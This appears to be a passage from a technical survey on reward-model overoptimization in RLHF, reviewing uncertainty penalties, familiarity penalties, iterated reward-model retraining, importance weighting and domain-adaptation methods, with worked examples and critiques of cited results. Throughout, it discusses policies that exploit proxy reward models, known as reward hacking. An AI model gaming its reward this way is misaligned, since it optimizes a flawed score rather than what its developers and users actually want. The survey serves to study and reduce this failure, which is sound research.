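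Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula. They treat the reward of each response as a probability distribution, which an ensemble or a Bayesian model can supply. They then imagine an adversary who can replace this distribution with a less favourable one but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The worst-case reward is

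−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E averages over the possible rewards r. The result approaches the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is very small. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², it is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

The two formulas can give different rewards when the distribution isn't normal. With β = 1, the exact formula gives the disputed response from the first example a reward of 0.71. The variance penalty gives it 0.21, which is below the lowest member's score of 0.3. Both formulas give the familiar response 0.99 and the far-off one 1.99, so the exact formula also fails to correct an error that all the members share.

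Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL penalty coefficient as β so that developers don't have to tune λ, although they note that the two needn't be equal. In the PPO runs by Coste and colleagues, the KL coefficient was 0.01 and λ was 0.5. The suggested rule would have set λ to 50, a hundred times as large. Hahami and colleagues say that a freely tuned λ may compensate for poorly calibrated variance estimates. With only five ensemble members, the estimated variance typically has an error of about 71%. They report no experiments, so they don't show how the rule performs under an initial shift.

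*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tests a distributional reward model in training. The method predicts a range for each reward, calibrates the range on held-out data and uses the uncertainty to adjust the rewards' weights in GRPO. The paper reports less reward hacking and better policies than with standard GRPO on three public preference datasets. The calibration method, conformal prediction, ordinarily guarantees correct ranges only for new data that resemble the held-out data. Both initial shift and policy drift can break that condition, and the comparison with standard GRPO doesn't measure how much protection remains.

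### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate unfamiliarity without using disagreement at all. Their method for best-of-n works as follows:

1. Sample responses from the policy and record the reward model's internal representation of each one.
2. Train a second network to predict these representations from the prompts and responses.
3. For each new candidate, use the squared prediction error as a measure of unfamiliarity.
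4. Select the candidate with the highest reward after subtracting a multiple of this error.

The prediction error should be small for responses like those in the second network's training data and larger for others. The method needs no preference labels. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, harder math problems from MATH-500, and varied reasoning tasks from BigBench-Hard. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

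| Task | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tasks, but on the two unfamiliar ones, selecting the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model worked best. On BigBench-Hard, including the reward halved the accuracy at n = 512. The reward model's errors among top-scored responses were evidently too severe for the penalty to offset.

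Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer that ignored the required format first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th and raised a correct, properly formatted answer from 976th to first.

The penalty also depends on the reward model's own features. When Yu and colleagues had the second network predict the output of a random network instead, the best accuracy at n = 512 on GSM8K fell from 81.0% to 74.9%. Larger networks predicted the reward model's features with about half the error of smaller ones but led to slightly worse answers being selected, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

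These experiments come closer to testing initial shift than the other 2026 work, but they shift only the prompts, and only relative to the predictor's training data. The predictor is trained on the policy's responses as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. If the reward model's data came from another model, the policy's most common responses could be unfamiliar to the reward model and still receive almost no penalty. In the earlier five-response example, this method would do little to correct proxy B's overrating of the most common response.

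Training the predictor on the reward model's training responses would avoid this problem. But if nearly all of the policy's responses are then unfamiliar, the penalty will be similar for all of them and hardly affect which one best-of-n selects. A penalty can identify scores that may be wrong, but it doesn't show which responses are better.

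## Retraining or reweighting the reward model as the policy moves

Correcting wrong scores, rather than only penalizing doubtful ones, requires changing the reward model. The most direct way is to label the current policy's responses and retrain on them. Some cheaper methods reuse the old labels, and others adapt the reward model to unlabelled responses.

### The predicted benefit of new labels

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), to predict how much new labels would help. Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k rounds of d/k each, and each round begins with a new reward model trained on the current policy's responses.

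1. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to gold reward.
2. All k rounds together add d(α − β log(d/k)).
3. Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, the total is d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. With the invented coefficients used earlier, α = 0.45 and β = 0.15, a single round peaks at d = 7.4 with a gold reward of 1.11. Covering the same distance in two rounds would give 1.88, and four rounds would give 2.64.

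The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how KL divergence grew in their runs. Retraining doesn't change the α term, so losses to noise remain.

The formula can't hold for very large k, because the predicted reward grows without limit as the rounds get shorter. Gao and colleagues expected their law to break down below some minimum distance. The assumptions also give an implausible result for longer rounds. If each round ran to its own peak, it would add another 1.11, so the tenth would help as much as the first.

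### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of reward model retraining. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and their gold model was the 7-billion-parameter model that Coste and colleagues had used. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy from the same starting checkpoint. They then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They used eight random seeds for nearly every configuration.

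In the best configuration, gold reward at a given KL divergence improved with every round and the proxy-gold gap narrowed. But the gains shrank, and for most methods they were small after the third round. The researchers plot the gains per round but do not tabulate them. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive at that divergence, although some overoptimization remained in every configuration.

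The choice of which labels to train on made a large difference. Combining the pairs from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Training only on the newest pairs, or on an equal sample from each round, kept the dataset at its original size and did somewhat worse. Both still clearly beat the first round, so the benefit didn't come only from having more data. Since the developer has already paid for the old labels, discarding them saves only computing time.

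Combining the reward models from different rounds worked less well than training one on their combined data. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the models' scores or weights did about as well as using only the latest model. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the minimum score did nearly as well as training on the combined data by the fourth round.

The second choice was where to restart the policy. Going back to the original fine-tuned policy in every round was most robust. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Their responses had also become less varied. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized most did not recover.

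These results don't fit the βd log k formula well. The formula describes continuing from the previous policy, which did worst. If the coefficients were constant, restarting from the original policy would produce the same curve every round, so the improvement across rounds means the coefficients changed. The test isn't decisive, because the formula assumes that a developer retrains after short distances, and these rounds were long enough to overoptimize badly. Nobody has fitted α and β to successive rounds.

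Repeated retraining also isn't guaranteed to reach a stable reward model, meaning one that retraining leaves unchanged after a policy has been optimized against it. Wolf and colleagues point out that the standard convergence proof requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's responses, and PPO doesn't ensure this.

### Why the old pairs give the wrong answer

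New labels are expensive, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Johannes Ackermann, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama, reuses the old ones. It identifies an inconsistency that arises when the reward model is *misspecified*, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true reward exactly. More data from the reference policy can't remove this inconsistency.

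Suppose summaries have one, two or three sentences, and the reward model can learn only a fixed bonus per sentence. Labellers always prefer the summary with the higher true reward.

| Sentences | True reward | Share under the old policy | Share under the new policy | New share divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45% | 5% | 1/9 |
| 2 | 1 | 45% | 45% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 10% | 50% | 5 |

A bonus of 1.6 per sentence minimizes the training loss on the old policy's pairs. Excluding pairs of equal length, it ranks 85% of those pairs correctly, but only 17% of the new policy's. The best bonus for the new policy is −1.0, which ranks 83% of its pairs correctly. More data from the old policy would only make the estimate of 1.6 more precise. A reward model that could score each length separately would be right for both policies.

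*Importance weighting* corrects the fit by making the old pairs count as often as the new policy would produce them. The weight of a pair is

w = π(y₁ | x) π(y₂ | x) / (π_ref(y₁ | x) π_ref(y₂ | x)).

In the example, a pair with two and three sentences gets a weight of 1 × 5 = 5, and a pair with one and two sentences gets 1/9. Retraining with each pair's loss multiplied by its weight changes the bonus to −1.0 without new labels.

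Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reweighted reward model approaches the best one for the new policy as the number of pairs grows. But their bound on the remaining error is proportional to the largest possible weight, which can be enormous for text.

### Training in stages

An exact correction would require retraining after every policy update, so the practical method works in stages:

1. Sample pairs from the reference policy, label them and train a reward model in the usual way.
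2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 samples.
3. Calculate the weight of every labelled pair under the new policy, and retrain the reward model on the same pairs with these weights.
4. Use the new policy as the starting point for measuring KL divergence, reset PPO's value network and optimizer, and return to step 2.

Step 4 moves the KL reference to the new policy because the retrained reward model should be most accurate near it. The KL penalty then limits only how far the policy moves within each stage.

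In the main test, Pythia-1B summarized Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled 278,496 pairs and compared the policy's summaries with the dataset's own. Over three seeds, the win rate was 62.9% for PPO and 73.6% for the three-stage method, with the same number of training samples. The gain was 9 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on the same task, but about 3 points for each policy on a chatbot task. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, Pythia-1B's win rate was 57.0% with PPO and 70.4% with the three-stage method.

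The method adds little time, with three stages taking 653 minutes compared with 549 for ordinary PPO. A further run with a single seed reached 74.4% after four stages and 74.9% after five, so the gains again became smaller.

Shorter stages did worse, contrary to what the βd log k formula suggests. The researchers think this is because the value network is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each reset.

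### How much the weights contribute

Raw importance weights vary too much to be useful for language models, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power of 0.001, which makes them almost equal.

Suppose the new policy is 40 nats from the old one, well within the range of their runs, and that log(π/π_ref) is normally distributed over the old policy's responses. The log weight of a typical pair is then −80, with a standard deviation of about 13. Multiplying the log weight by 0.001 gives −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.013, so the typical weight rises from e⁻⁸⁰ to 0.92 and most weights are within about 1% of that. A common factor of 0.92 has little effect on training. Only differences between pairs can change what the reward model learns, and for one pair to count twice as much as another, its raw weight would have to be e⁶⁹³ times as large.

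The researchers say the exponent is roughly equivalent to averaging the probability ratios over tokens. For the chatbot task, where responses have 106 tokens, a true geometric mean over a pair of responses would need an exponent of 1/212, almost five times as large. In the sentence-length example, an exponent of 0.001 would change the weights from 5 and 1/9 to 1.002 and 0.998, and the learned bonus would stay at about 1.6.

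The ablation, which used one seed, also suggests that other parts of the method matter more:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a reset value network and optimizer | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moved KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. This change also weakens the KL penalty, but that can't explain the whole gain, because ordinary PPO with the best penalty coefficient still did worse than the full method.

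At most 4.2 points can be attributed to the retrained reward model, and some of that may come from retraining itself rather than from the weights. A second reward model trained on the same pairs makes somewhat different errors, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first may lose some of its advantage under the second. Isolating the effect of the weights would require a control run that moves the KL reference and retrains the reward model with equal weights, which is missing.

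In another two-stage test, the win rate did not clearly depend on the exponent, as it should have if the weights were responsible for the gain. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At 0.03, a pair one standard deviation above the average would count about 1.5 times as much as an average pair, yet the results were no better than at 0.001. The experiments therefore support training in stages but provide little evidence that importance weighting itself works at this scale.

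### Adapting to unlabelled responses

A developer can always sample more responses from the current policy, so several methods use these responses without labels. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented one that guesses the labels. It samples ten responses to each prompt, groups them by meaning and treats a response from the largest group as preferred. On Reddit summaries with Pythia-1B, it reached 57.1%, below ordinary PPO, and its results varied widely between seeds.

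*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, which trains one network on labelled pairs from a *source* domain and unlabelled responses from a *target* domain. A reward head learns to rank the responses in each labelled pair. A second head, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the network's internal representations of the two domains, which the network learns to reduce. If good responses from both domains end up close together, the ranking learned on the source also works on the target. Unlike importance weighting, this doesn't require the two domains to overlap.

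DIAL used labelled English Reddit answers and unlabelled translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese to raise average accuracy on the translations from 62.1% to 66.1%. A reward model trained on labelled translations did no better. This was a favourable case because the domains differed only in language. In a harder test, the labels covered short fragments of student arguments and the target was full essays. DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.56, only about a seventh of the way to the 0.86 achieved by training on labelled essays.

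Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL to counter policy drift. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO on 227 prompts that test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful. After each pass through the prompts, they sampled new responses and adapted the reward model to them. Across three seeds, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model. But adaptation also gave the reward model extra training on the labelled pairs, and no control run separated the effect of that training from the effect of adapting to the new responses.

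Matching representations can also make a reward model worse. Wu and Choudhury warn that the network may match the domains without matching good responses to good ones. Overoptimization makes this more likely. If half of the labelled responses are good but 90% of the drifted policy's responses are bad, matching the two distributions forces the network to represent many bad responses like good ones.

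Their theoretical guarantee doesn't account for this problem. It bounds the error on the target domain by the error on the source domain plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two. The proof doesn't require similar pairs to have the same true ranking in both domains, and the bound can fail when they don't.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which uses an attention layer to combine the policy's final-layer activations with the reward model's own representation of a response. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scored responses to each prompt and trains the attention layer and scoring head on these pairs as if they were labelled. An extra loss term spreads out the scores within each group of responses. The updates take little compute because the rest of the reward model doesn't change.

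The table compares R2M with simpler variants, all trained with RLOO. The chat figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, and the summarization figures are win rates for Pythia-2.8B.

| Reward model | Chat | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Further training on labelled pairs before RLOO | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring head updated on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
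| Policy activations added without training | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating the scoring head on its own labels helped on chat but lowered the summarization win rate by more than 8 points. The policy's activations seem to matter, since replacing them with random noise reduced the chat figure to 25.4%. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% with the Llama policy. Other models wrote the UltraFeedback responses, so this doesn't measure on-policy accuracy.

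R2M takes its labels from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model gives its highest score to a bad response, the next update trains it to score that response even higher relative to the others. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a related method that leaves out ambiguous responses before updating the reward head. This may remove some wrong labels, but not those the reward model assigns with high confidence.

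The theory behind R2M doesn't show that the method repairs drift either. The paper bounds the reward error by C + ΔL for an ordinary reward model and by C√(1 − γ) + ΔL for R2M, where Δ measures the distribution shift, L and C are constants, and γ describes how well the combined representation matches an ideal one. R2M reduces only the first term, which doesn't depend on the shift. The paper concludes that the benefit becomes more pronounced as the shift grows, but the bounds imply that the relative benefit shrinks. With C = 1 and γ = 0.75, R2M halves the bound when ΔL = 0 but lowers it by only 10% when ΔL = 4.

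### When old and new responses hardly overlap

Importance weighting works best when the policy has drifted only a little, because the old pairs still include many responses that the new policy might write. As the policy moves further, a few pairs receive nearly all the weight. The number of equally weighted pairs that would be as informative is usually estimated by dividing the number of pairs by the average squared weight. If the log ratios are normally distributed, that average is e^(4K), where K is the KL divergence. The 278,496 summarization pairs would then be equivalent to about 5,100 equally weighted pairs at 1 nat, 93 at 2 nats and fewer than 2 at 3 nats. Reinforcement learning often moves the policy tens of nats, which is why the exponent used to flatten the weights has to be so close to zero. The flattened weights are stable, but they no longer correct much for the policy's drift.

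A large initial shift can cause the same problem before optimization begins. The bound by Tang and colleagues holds only if the reward model's training distribution covers everything the policy can write. Language models meet this condition in theory because they give every possible response some probability, but a finite dataset may contain nothing similar to what the policy writes. In the earlier five-response example, if the policy that generated the training data never wrote the response that proxy B overrates, there would be no pair containing that response to reweight.

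The weights may also be impossible to calculate, because they require the probability of each labelled response under the model that wrote it. Public preference datasets often contain responses from closed models for which these probabilities aren't available. The method also assumes that the prompts stay the same, so it doesn't correct for unfamiliar ones.

Moving the KL reference doesn't correct an initial shift either, because the reward model may already be inaccurate where the first stage starts. DIAL can use target responses that don't overlap with the labelled ones, but it closed less than half of the gap on the essays.

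If the initial shift is large, the reward model therefore needs new labels on the reference policy's own responses, preferably before optimization begins. This may not require a completely new dataset, since Razin and colleagues recovered about three quarters of the lost on-policy accuracy by replacing half of the other models' pairs with the policy's own. It is unclear how to schedule later rounds then, because both Wolf and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues started with reward models trained on the policy's own responses.
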